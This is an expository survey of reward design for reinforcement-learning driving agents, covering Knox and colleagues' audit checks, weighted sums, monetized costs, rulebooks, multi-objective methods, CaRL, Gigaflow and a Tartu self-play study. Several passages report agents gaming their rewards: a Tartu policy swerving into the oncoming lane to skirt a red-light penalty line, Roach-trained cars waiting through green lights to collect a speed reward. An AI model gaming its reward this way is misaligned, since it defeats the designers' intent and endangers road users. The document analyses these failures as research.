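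The fifth check compares each reward with a list of eight outcomes that a driving reward should count: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside. All ten closely studied rewards omitted at least one. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments were highly subjective. For example, a penalty for acceleration covers part of a passenger's comfort, but not the fright of being driven by someone who brakes safely but late. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the crash calculations, although a reward with no term for comfort does not directly encourage comfortable driving.

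Redundancy can be hard to avoid. A reward might penalise both collisions and repair bills, and so count damage to the car twice. The designer can't just drop one of them, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair bill also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, and then removing the last. Failing this check is only a warning, because double counting makes the total hard to judge but does no harm if the total happens to be right.

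The seventh check is for trial-and-error tuning of the reward, which all eight teams that described their process had used. Knox and colleagues consider it acceptable in two situations. A designer may tune a shaping bonus that is kept separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the method for solving the task, not part of the task's definition. A designer may also change the reward after watching a policy and realising that the task needs a better definition, for example because passengers dislike late braking. Knox and colleagues object when a designer changes the definition of good driving to suit a particular algorithm that had trouble learning it.

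The last check is whether a paper states its reward, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a run. Only one of the ten papers stated them all. These details change what a reward means. A deduction of 0.1 per step removes 1 point per second when steps last a tenth of a second, but only 0.05 points per second when they last two seconds. For the highway paper, even the first author didn't know how long a simulator frame lasted, so Knox and colleagues had to assume 30 frames per second.

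They conjecture that papers with incomplete descriptions also tend to have worse rewards. But the only complete description was CIRL's, and its reward ranks a crash above staying parked. A complete description does make such errors easier for other people to find.

### Would a heavy penalty keep the car parked?

Lenient crash penalties may help in practice because a car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly. If each crash is heavily penalized, the car may learn not to drive, since that earns more reward at its current skill level, and then it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

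Suppose the novice crashes once every 20 kilometres and earns 1 point per kilometre. With a penalty of 100 per crash, crashes subtract 5 points per kilometre, so driving loses a net 4 points per kilometre and parking is better. With a penalty of 3, driving gains a net 0.85 points per kilometre and the car keeps practising. But once the car has improved to one crash per 1,000 kilometres, the penalty of 3 subtracts only 0.003 points per kilometre, so the car has almost nothing to gain from driving more safely.

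*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its own driving reward with 14 others in CARLA. Two of those consisted only of a collision penalty, and the cars trained on them averaged 0.37 and 0.43 kilometres per hour and completed about 1 per cent of their routes. These two rewards gave the cars nothing for moving, so standing still already earned the highest possible return. A small penalty would have made parking just as attractive in principle, so the result offers little support for the argument about a heavy penalty combined with a reward for progress.

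Other results in the same study suggest that cars can stop for different reasons. One method, which rewarded progress and overtaking as well as safety, produced a car that averaged 1.25 kilometres per hour and never completed a route without a collision. When Wasif and colleagues removed the part of their own reward that scores speed, lane position, heading and stability, the average speed fell from 19.4 to 0.58 kilometres per hour. They interpret this as the loss of a safety veto, but the car barely moved, so losing the reward for speed seems a likelier explanation. Testing the objection would require varying the size of the crash penalty while keeping the reward for progress fixed, and none of these comparisons did that.

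Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a learner could get stuck. They suggest starting it from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, so that it can earn a positive return despite the full penalty. Or the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves, stopping at the value in the true reward. In the example, a penalty of 15 would keep the novice driving, and the penalty could rise to 800 when the car crashed only once per 1,000 kilometres.

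Temporarily reducing the penalty is a kind of shaping. It may favour reckless policies while it lasts, but it no longer affects which policy is best once the full penalty applies. The definition of acceptable driving stays the same throughout, whereas a permanently lenient reward changes that definition to fit the novice's limitations.

This reply seems right about what the reward should be, but Knox and colleagues had not shown that training would work, and they list a demonstration as future research. One difficulty is that crashes become rare as the car improves. Each method in the *DriveMind* comparison trained for a million steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as is common in CARLA, that is about 28 hours, or 550 kilometres at 20 kilometres per hour. A car as safe as the sober teenager would probably finish that training without a crash. To learn from the final increases in the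 penalty, it would need far more driving or a simulator set up to put it in danger.

### Rewards published since the audit

No later driving reward seems to have gone through all eight checks. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for comprehensive ways to validate driving rewards and found only these. It objects that some are impractical to do by hand, such as checking whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour anywhere in a task as complicated as driving. It suggests that software for generating dangerous traffic situations could be a first step towards automating the checks. The objection is fair for the loophole check, but it applies much less to the comparison with a parked car, which needs only a few estimated returns.

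Parts of the audit are easy to repeat on newer rewards. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trains cars in traffic made up of copies of the same policy. Its reward gives 0.25 for each waypoint, a marker along the route, and deducts *C*(1 + 0.1*v*) for hitting another vehicle, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *C* is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the largest possible penalty is 2 points, the reward for eight waypoints. Counting only these two terms, a car that passes nine waypoints and then crashes outscores one that stays parked. For the reward to require as much care as the drunk teenager takes, the waypoints would have to be about 250 kilometres apart.

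The penalties are random so that the simulation contains different kinds of drivers, which means some leniency is deliberate. But even the strictest setting fails the second check. Cars also receive reward for driving near the centre of the road, much as they did under the older rewards.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a base penalty of 5 for a collision and a reward of 0.25 per waypoint, so 20 waypoints offset a crash. It deducts 3.5 for unnecessary idling, which discourages the car from standing still but also makes parking less attractive relative to crashing. The reward of 2.75 for braking for an obstacle ahead is also shaping, and a designer should check whether a car can collect it repeatedly by creeping forward and braking again.

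The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has separate terms for distance gained along the lane and for speed. The distance gained in a time step is the speed along the lane multiplied by the length of the step, so the two terms largely count the same thing, which is the subject of the sixth check. The reward also penalises distance from the lane centre. *DriveMind* goes further by multiplying its scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability, so a car that swerves well out of its lane to avoid a cyclist can lose that whole part of its reward.

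*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and smooth steering among the common rewards in CARLA research. It also mentions small bonuses for each time step without a collision, which a parked car can earn as easily as a moving one.

Some newer work tries to address the problems the audit identified. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a large collision penalty, with the stated aim of making collision avoidance outweigh every other objective. Whether the penalty achieves this depends on how much reward a car can collect before it crashes, so the designers would still need to compare the two amounts. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) is meant to prevent several of the flaws while the designer is still writing the reward. It starts with people's objectives, selects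 a small set of outcomes that covers them without overlap, and then uses people's preferences to narrow down the weights. That could prevent a reward from ranking a crash above a parked car, but only if someone asks people to compare those two outcomes.

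## What a driving reward must count, and how to combine it

After asking people to compare a crash with a parked car, the designer still has to decide what else a driving reward should count and whose interests each item represents. Passengers want to arrive quickly and without being frightened. The car's owner, perhaps a taxi company, pays for fuel and wear. Cyclists, pedestrians and people in other cars share the danger of a collision but not the benefit of the trip. Residents breathe the exhaust, and governments maintain the roads and enforce the law. Knox and colleagues also list manufacturers, research funders and society at large. The weight each group deserves may differ between manufacturers and regions, so the researchers consider writing a separate reward for each setting, or one reward that takes the setting as an input.

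Official statistics cover much less than this. California requires developers to report miles per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Developers must also report every collision, which gives miles per collision. Each figure covers only distance and one kind of bad event. The two can also move in opposite directions, because a safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions but lowers miles per disengagement.

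### Three attributes that are hard to measure

One way to reward progress is to give the car the share of the route it covers at each step, so that a complete trip earns 1. A car that always stops halfway then averages 0.5, and so does a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels, since a passenger stranded halfway may be worse off than one who never left. How much worse depends on the errand, which the car usually has no information about. Someone going to a drug store for urgent medicine loses more than someone going for a snack.

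Potential-based shaping fixes part of this. The designer can base the reward on where the trip ends, say 1 for the destination, 0 for home and −0.5 for halfway, and use the share of the route covered only as a potential that drops to zero when the trip ends. The car that always stops halfway then averages −0.5, and the one that cancels half its trips averages 0.5. The designer still has to guess how bad it is for the passenger to be left halfway, which the −0.5 represents.

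Obeying the law is harder to express in a reward. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours spent with police and courts, or prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. These penalties also leave out the cost to the police and courts. If the designer adds such costs, the collision penalty may already include some of them. A car trained only on the penalties a driver incurs could learn to speed wherever there are no cameras.

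Passengers can have a bad ride even when there is no accident. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 15 metres per second. To stop at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it has to start braking 56 metres away. If it waits until it is 25 metres away, it can still stop safely, but for about two seconds the passengers wonder whether it has detected the queue. A penalty for collisions would miss this entirely, and a penalty for hard braking would cover the abrupt stop but not the wait before it.

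Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers for ratings, but self-reports are biased, and a survey after every ride might annoy people. They suggest that whether passengers use the service again may be more informative. But repeat use also depends on prices and waiting times, so it would be a poor measure of a particular stop. A penalty for a short time to collision, meaning the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed, would register the late brake. It would measure danger rather than fear, so a screen showing that the car had detected the queue might calm the passengers without changing the penalty.

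### A cyclist and a solid line

A driving reward has to combine its attributes, even when each is measured well. Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, which the law forbids crossing even to overtake a cyclist. The oncoming lane looks empty. The car can wait behind until the line ends, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line and leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of space. All the figures here are invented.

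| | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 40 s | 0 s | 2 s |
| Shortfall from a 1.5-metre gap | 0 cm | 70 cm | 0 cm |
| Time over the line | 0 s | 0 s | 4 s |
| Risk of death to the cyclist, per billion | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Risk of death to people in cars, per billion | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The usual method is a weighted sum of the attributes. Suppose the designer deducts 1 point per second of delay, 5 for every 10 centimetres missing from the gap and 5 per second over the line. Waiting then loses 40 points, squeezing past loses 35 and crossing the line loses 22, so the car crosses. A weighted sum works with any standard learning algorithm, and every attribute keeps some influence, so a large gain on one can outweigh a small loss on another.

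But suppose the designer wants a more law-abiding car and doubles the penalty for being over the line. Crossing now loses 42 points, so the car squeezes past the cyclist instead. The designer couldn't tell from the points alone that a larger line penalty would leave the cyclist less room. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, notes that designers have no intuitive guide to such weights, and that the best weights may change with the manoeuvre. Most of the papers it covers added their reward terms together.

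### Putting a price on each outcome

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add the outcomes without choosing weights. The total would be the expected change in net profit across everyone affected. For outcomes without a market price, the designer would use what people are willing to pay.

Governments already have such a figure for deaths, the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. It reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay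 $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

At this value, a one-in-a-billion risk of death costs 1.42 cents. The US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* also gives a value of travel time. If we assume $18 an hour for one passenger, each second of delay costs half a cent. Waiting behind the cyclist then costs 21.4 cents, squeezing past costs 28.4 cents, and crossing the line costs 6.7 cents.

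Crossing is the cheapest option, but its cost doesn't yet include a penalty for breaking the law. If the fine is $100 and the police catch one offender in a thousand, the expected fine of 10 cents raises the cost of crossing to 16.7 cents, and the car still crosses. With a $200 fine, crossing costs 26.7 cents and the car waits. Adding the fine may also count the danger from oncoming traffic twice, since the risk figures already include it.

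People can challenge a price in money in a way they can't challenge "5 points per second". The price also changes with the situation. If a lorry appears in the oncoming lane and raises the total risk of crossing to 40 in a billion, crossing costs at least 57 cents and the car waits. With the weighted sum, the car would still have crossed, because the sum had no term for that risk.

The main objection is that small benefits to many people can outweigh a serious risk to one. With 30 passengers in the vehicle and the other figures unchanged, the two-second delay costs 30 cents, so crossing costs about 46 cents with the $100 fine, while squeezing past still costs 28. The vehicle therefore squeezes past, too close to the cyclist, because this saves each passenger two seconds. An economist could reply that this correctly adds up what everyone would pay, but the cyclist hasn't agreed to the exchange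 and receives none of the saving.

### Ranking the rules

Another approach is to rank the objectives. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described a method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores how badly an outcome violates it. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that slowing down still reduces the violation when the car can't avoid a collision.

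A rulebook puts these rules in order of priority, but it may leave some pairs unordered. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* that *x* violates more, there is a higher-priority rule *r′* that *x* violates less:

$$x\lesssim y\iff\forall r\,\bigl[\,r(x)>r(y)\Rightarrow\exists\,r'>r:\;r'(x)<r'(y)\,\bigr]$$

Ranking objectives works well when one is clearly more important. For example, a car that can't stop in time for an obstacle in its lane will cross a double solid line if its rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above respecting the line. Nobody has to decide how many seconds over the line equal one collision, and a regulator can read the order directly.

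In the cyclist example, suppose the rules on the gap and the line both rank above delay. Waiting violates neither, so it beats both ways of passing, whether the delay is 40 seconds or 40 minutes. In a similar example, Censi and colleagues put a rule against blocked trajectories at the top. If such a rule treats any wait over 30 seconds as blocked, waiting longer than that becomes the worst option. The car then crosses the line if the gap rule ranks above the line rule, and squeezes past the cyclist if the order is reversed. If the rulebook doesn't rank those two rules, it doesn't determine which way to pass. The 30-second limit also brings back a numerical trade-off, since a 29-second wait is acceptable and a 31-second wait is not.

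Censi and colleagues see an advantage in leaving some rules unordered. They prove that a designer can add a priority, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference the rulebook already had. A country could therefore publish a basic rulebook for local authorities to extend. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a weighted sum is the special case of a rulebook whose rules are equally important, and a strict ranking is the special case whose rules are completely ordered. A designer can therefore rank some objectives and weigh others against one another. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) gives an example with collision avoidance at the top and two other objectives left unordered below it.

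Strict priority is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so if any reduction in that risk outranks everything else, the car should never drive. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) is another attempt to extend the method to risk. Errors in learned estimates make the problem worse. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, warn that a strict ranking can make a car give up substantial progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and so stay still.

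Their method ranks the objectives in the order safety, risk, lane keeping, progress, comfort. Safety here means avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while risk covers near misses. For each objective, a neural network estimates the range of returns each action might bring. Starting with safety, the method removes actions that are worse by more than a set tolerance, then compares the remaining actions on the next objective. With this order, the car would wait behind the cyclist unless spending four seconds over the line fell within the tolerance for lane keeping.

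Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, at junctions without traffic lights. They trained each policy three times and evaluated it on three junctions not used in training. In the heaviest traffic, the best version with a complete order succeeded on 63.7 per cent of runs, compared with 43.4 per cent for a standard algorithm trained on a weighted sum. Its collision rate was 35.3 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent for the standard algorithm.

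This is a large improvement, but a car that collides on a third of its runs is far from usable. The comparison tested only one set of weights, so it doesn't show that ranking beats every weighted sum. Halving the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 raised success in the heaviest traffic from 45.5 to 63.7 per cent. Those were the only two values tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tolerance of zero would have left the car stationary. Ranking removes the need to choose weights, but someone still has to choose the tolerances.

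### Leaving the trade-off open

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate during training and lets someone choose the weights later. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) applies it to a simulated lorry on a three-lane highway. The reward has three parts, all measured in money. The first is the revenue from a completed journey minus the cost of any collision, the second is the driver's pay, and the third is the cost of energy. The policy takes the weights as an input, so the operator can change how the lorry drives without retraining the policy.

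This suits costs that change over time. If electricity becomes more expensive, the company can raise the weight on energy the same day. With equal weights, the total is the sum of the costs in dollars. Unequal weights should reflect a change in prices, because otherwise a dollar of one cost counts for more than a dollar of another.

A weighted sum of costs can rule out reasonable compromises. Suppose one policy costs $10 in time and nothing in energy, another costs nothing in time and $10 in energy, and a third costs $6 of each. For any weights that add up to 1, the third policy has a weighted cost of $6, and at least one of the others has a weighted cost of $5 or less, so an operator who wants to keep both costs moderate can't get the third policy by adjusting the weights. Pathare and colleagues search only for policies that are best under some set of weights, so they would not look for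 this one.

The more serious objection is that the person who chooses the weights may not be the one who bears the risk. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* lets users adjust aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency as their preferences change. In the first weighted sum for the cyclist, lowering the penalty for a narrow gap from 5 points to 3 reduces the loss from squeezing past to 21 points, one less than the loss from crossing. A passenger could make that change for a slightly faster trip, at the cyclist's risk. It seems reasonable to let passengers trade comfort against speed, but not to let them set the weight on other people's safety.

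### Sharing the risk

Adding up risk also hides who bears it. A car that counted only the danger to people in cars would choose squeezing past (1 in a billion) over crossing (3 in a billion), even though squeezing past raises the cyclist's risk from 1 to 19 in a billion. A collision also affects the cyclist more because the car is much heavier. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6.

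Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used this difference in training. Each road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its estimated harm, which depends on that change in speed. Their "ethical" cost is a weighted sum of three quantities: the average risk, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the car itself. The agent is trained to maximise an ordinary driving reward while keeping the total cost under a cap.

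They trained the agents in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested them on 75 others. These are the average risks at the strictest of three caps:

| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Driving reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost, capped | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost, capped | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The selfish cost also produces most of the reduction in risk to others, probably because a car that avoids collisions to lower its own risk also avoids hitting other people. The ethical cost reduces the risk further, but the difference is small compared with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Li and Okhrin also report that the ethical car was safer for itself than the selfish one, but this was true at only two of the three caps. At the loosest cap, the selfish car had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 compared with 0.031.

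In one recorded scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with congestion in the oncoming lane. The car trained only on the driving reward starts to overtake with a very small gap, while the ethical car stays behind the cyclist. The researchers selected this scene, so it illustrates the behaviour but not how often it occurs.

The equality term can improve the reward even when nobody becomes safer. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 10 and the passenger's is 0, in any unit. The average is 5 and the difference is 10, so with a weight of 1 each, the cost is 15. If the passenger's risk rises to 9 and the cyclist's stays at 10, the cost falls to 10.5. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. A smaller weight on the difference avoids it in this case, so choosing the weight is a moral decision as well as a technical one.

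### What has changed since 2024

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort that a driving reward could use. The existing safety standards cover other matters. The main comfort standard measures vibration through the spine and depends on the passenger's age and height, so it is little use in a taxi whose passengers keep changing. Many of the rewards reviewed gave the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. None of the reviewed papers adapted its reward to the driving context or had a way to relax one traffic rule to obey another. They also consistently overlooked fuel and other costs. The review proposed rulebooks as a better way to combine objectives. To adapt rewards to context, it suggested reward machines, which divide a task into stages and give each stage its own reward.

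Researchers have since made progress on several of these problems. Abouelazm and colleagues describe two earlier rewards based on rulebooks, one of which improved driving in situations that called for an exception to a traffic rule. Both still turned the ranking into a single number for training, whereas the 2026 method keeps the objectives separate. Pathare and colleagues included operating costs in the reward. Policies that accept new weights can adapt to at least some changes of context.

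Papers on driving rewards define safety differently. Abouelazm and colleagues define it as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Pathare and colleagues also include reaching the destination, and Li and Okhrin multiply the probability of a collision by its harm. Two cars could therefore earn good safety scores for quite different driving.

### Who may set the weights

Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities, based on public debate, and leave developers to settle the rest, which could include whether to squeeze past a cyclist or cross a line. Developers may also have interests of their own. In another of the paper's examples, the car must hit either an object in its lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the object. That may also be the less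 harmful choice, but the car would hit the object even if it weren't.

Li and Okhrin give all road users equal weight in their ethical cost, and they describe extra protection for pedestrians and cyclists as a simple adjustment. It is simple to program, but people may disagree about how much extra protection to give. Li and Okhrin cite the Moral Machine Experiment, which found that preferences about whom a car should spare vary widely between cultures. National rules might therefore give cyclists more protection in some countries than in others.

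Official valuations of life are disputed too. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued a child's statistical life at twice an adult's. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a comment by W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who saw "no sound rationale" for the proposal. Critics could challenge the doubled value because the commission had published it and invited comments. Outsiders can't scrutinize a weight in a company's driving software this way unless the company discloses it or a regulator asks for it.

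## Driving policies trained at scale, and cars on the road

Nobody knows the right weights for a driving reward, so researchers have looked for ways to make the choice matter less. Two notable approaches from 2025 and 2026 both depend on very large amounts of simulated driving. CaRL, from the University of Tübingen, reduces the reward to almost a single term, the share of the route the car has covered. Gigaflow, from Apple, keeps more terms but gives every simulated driver different weights.

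### Paying only for the route

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reward used by an earlier driving agent called Roach. That reward adds up terms for having the right speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules determine at each moment. The learner gets feedback at every step, but some of it encourages bad driving. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a car earns the speed reward just by waiting. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator have long reds and short greens, and some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but even after training they still slowed down when approaching a green light.

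The replacement is much shorter:

$$r_t=RC_t\prod p_t-T$$

*RC_t* is the percentage of the route the car covers in one time step. Each factor *p_t* equals 1 while the car obeys a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and falls below 1 while it breaks the rule. If a car covers 0.2 per cent of the route in a step and a speeding factor of 0.5 applies, it earns 0.1 points and can't earn the other 0.1 later. A major infraction ends the run. The deduction *T* applies only at the end of the run, and is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else. A car can earn at most 100 points per trip, so it can't raise its total by looping or waiting.

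As in most of the audited rewards, most of what the car loses in a crash is the reward for the rest of the route. It loses 91 points if it crashes a tenth of the way along, but only 11 if it crashes nine-tenths of the way along. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept *T* small so that a novice that crashes constantly still has an incentive to start driving.

This reward fails the comparison with a parked car that Knox and colleagues used in their audit. A car that drives well and crashes halfway scores 50 − 1, or 49, while a parked car scores 0. On a 1.5-kilometre route, a car has to cover only 15 metres before crashing to match the parked car's score. Jaeger and colleagues argue correctly that the best policy under their reward is also the best under the benchmark, because finishing the route without an infraction earns the top score on both. But a reward also has to rank policies that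 fall short of that, and their final policy completed only 82 per cent of its routes on average.

The reward also has no term for arriving sooner. Jaeger and colleagues rely instead on the discount factor, which determines how much a delay matters.

### Why a larger batch changed the winner

The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), improves a policy through many small updates. Each update averages over a mini-batch of recorded driving steps. Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on both rewards with two mini-batch sizes and measured CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction. These are averages over five training runs:

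| Reward | 256 steps per mini-batch | 1,024 steps per mini-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, the simple reward gave the learner too little guidance. With larger batches, it did better than the complex Roach reward, whose performance collapsed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that random variation between updates can help a policy escape poor behavior, and that larger batches reduce this variation. Under the Roach reward, the poor behavior was staying parked. A stationary car keeps its rewards for position and heading and loses only the reward for speed, whereas a car that starts moving before it can steer loses all three. Under the simple reward, a stationary car earns nothing, so it has no reward to lose by moving.

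This explanation is plausible, but the Roach cars may simply have needed longer training. The researchers enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, so if the total amount of driving stayed the same, the policy received only a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the Roach cars had begun to accelerate but hadn't yet learned to steer. Even so, only the simple reward worked with the larger batch.

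Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. With a mini-batch of 16,384 and 300 million steps of experience, which took eight graphics processors a week, the simple reward's score rose to 64. The original Roach method scored 22, but most of that gap comes from better settings and 30 times as much driving. When each reward had its preferred mini-batch size and no extra data, the simple reward scored 38 and Roach's scored 34. The simple reward's main advantage seems to be that it allows training to scale up. A planner built from hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, but it had advance information about the hazards on each route that no real car would have.

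Jaeger and colleagues also had to add to the reward when they moved to nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Each nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and the existing reward would not have discouraged collisions after that point. They added a constant bonus for every frame in which the run continues, even if the car is parked.

### One network, many drivers

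Gigaflow uses self-play, meaning that copies of the policy being trained control the other road users. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) put up to 150 agents on each simulated map and had them drive about 1.6 billion kilometres in total. This took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost less than $8,000.

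Each agent's reward combines:

- reaching its goal
- avoiding collisions
- keeping to the centre of the lane and pointing along it
- penalties for running red lights and stop signs
- penalties for accelerating too hard or changing acceleration too abruptly.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, though its lane terms are the sort of shaping that Knox and colleagues warned about. Unusually, each agent draws its own reward weights at random, and the network receives them as input along with its observations of the road. This is called reward conditioning.

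Suppose that waiting at a red light costs 3 points in delay, and that each agent's penalty for running the light is a random number between 0 and 10. An agent with a penalty of 2 does best by driving through, and one with a penalty of 8 does best by waiting. The network can learn both responses because it receives the number, and about 30 per cent of agents will run the light. If the researchers hid the number, the network would have to treat all agents alike. The average penalty is 5, so every agent would wait. The same holds for any weighted sum. If a policy π cannot observe its weights *c*, then in the same traffic

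$$\mathbb{E}_c\,[\,J_c(\pi)\,]=J_{\mathbb{E}[c]}(\pi)$$

Training with random reward weights that the policy can't observe is therefore equivalent to training on their average. If the policy can observe them, a single network can learn a range of driving styles. In Gigaflow, some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run traffic lights, and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. No agent can observe another's weights, so none can safely assume that a car approaching a red light will stop.

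The amount of driving also makes up for how rarely a good driver crashes. At one crash per 75,000 kilometres, the rough figure for a sober American teenager, 1.6 billion kilometres would contain about 21,000 crashes. Gigaflow also discards up to 80 per cent of its recorded steps, dropping those whose outcome was close to what the system had predicted, so that more of the training covers unusual moments.

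The finished policy, trained without any human driving data, beat specialised systems on three benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. That figure comes from traffic made up of copies of the same policy, so it doesn't predict how often the policy would have an incident among human drivers.

Later projects criticise Gigaflow's simulated world more than its reward. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps and that all its agents move in the same way. According to *SHRED* (2026), even the pedestrians follow a model of how a bicycle moves, which would prevent them from stepping sideways. *SHRED* gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards, goals and ways of moving.

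Varying the reward weights during training also postpones the choice of weights. The policy learns many driving styles, and someone has to choose which one the passenger will get before it drives a real car.

### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia followed Gigaflow's approach, using a detailed map of the city where they hope to deploy a car. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 on three CARLA benchmarks, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. The lower scores don't cast much doubt on Gigaflow's, because the researchers weren't trying to match them. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and their two policies trained on 57 and 630 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. The paper's analysis of what went wrong is more useful than the comparison of scores.

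The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward for touching the line while the light is red. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by one of the policies. In about 16 per cent of them, the car hacked the reward by swinging into the oncoming lane, going around the end of the line and driving through the junction without a penalty.

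In the other 84 per cent, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red. The training reward allowed this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction by then. A raw count of violations would have combined an exploit with a difference between how the reward and CARLA define running a red light. Gigaflow's cars ran very few red lights, although its reward treated red lights in much the same way, as far as the Tartu researchers could tell.

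The researchers deliberately left out any penalty for crossing a stop line, so the cars had no incentive to stop at stop signs. They did this because the map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs, and yield signs are far more common in Tartu. They examined 117 stop-sign violations and found that in 62 per cent there was nobody the car needed to give way to. In 24 per cent the car did give way but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The researchers believe that Gigaflow handled stop lines the same way, but they couldn't be sure because its paper contains conflicting claims about them. Knox and colleagues' check for incomplete descriptions was meant to catch this sort of gap.

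In one test, the researchers set up 63 meetings between two copies of the policy, one on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. They timed each meeting so that the cars would collide if neither slowed down. None collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one case, so the policy had learned to avoid collisions but not who has priority.

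They would not have learned that from their reward. Two cars avoid a collision whether the car on the main road or the one on the side road goes first, so long as both follow the same convention. A policy trained only with copies of itself can settle on either convention. A human driver on the main road expects to go first, and a car that follows the opposite convention could pull out in front of them.

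The policy was also inconsistent around pedestrians. It stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it usually passed behind them, but in 15 per cent of cases it passed in front.

Reward conditioning, by contrast, worked as intended. A tenth of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1, and these cars were involved in 49 per cent of the collisions. If the weight had made no difference, they would have been involved in about 19 per cent.

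### Traffic that isn't made of copies

In a more general test, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues compared a simple reward with a complex one (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, May 2026). The simple reward covered reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The complex one added terms for comfort, lane alignment and the like. The researchers trained policies on each reward by self-play for 100 billion steps, then tested them on 1,000 difficult scenarios with two kinds of traffic. One kind was controlled by a self-play policy and the other by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that makes each car follow its lane and adjust to the car in front.

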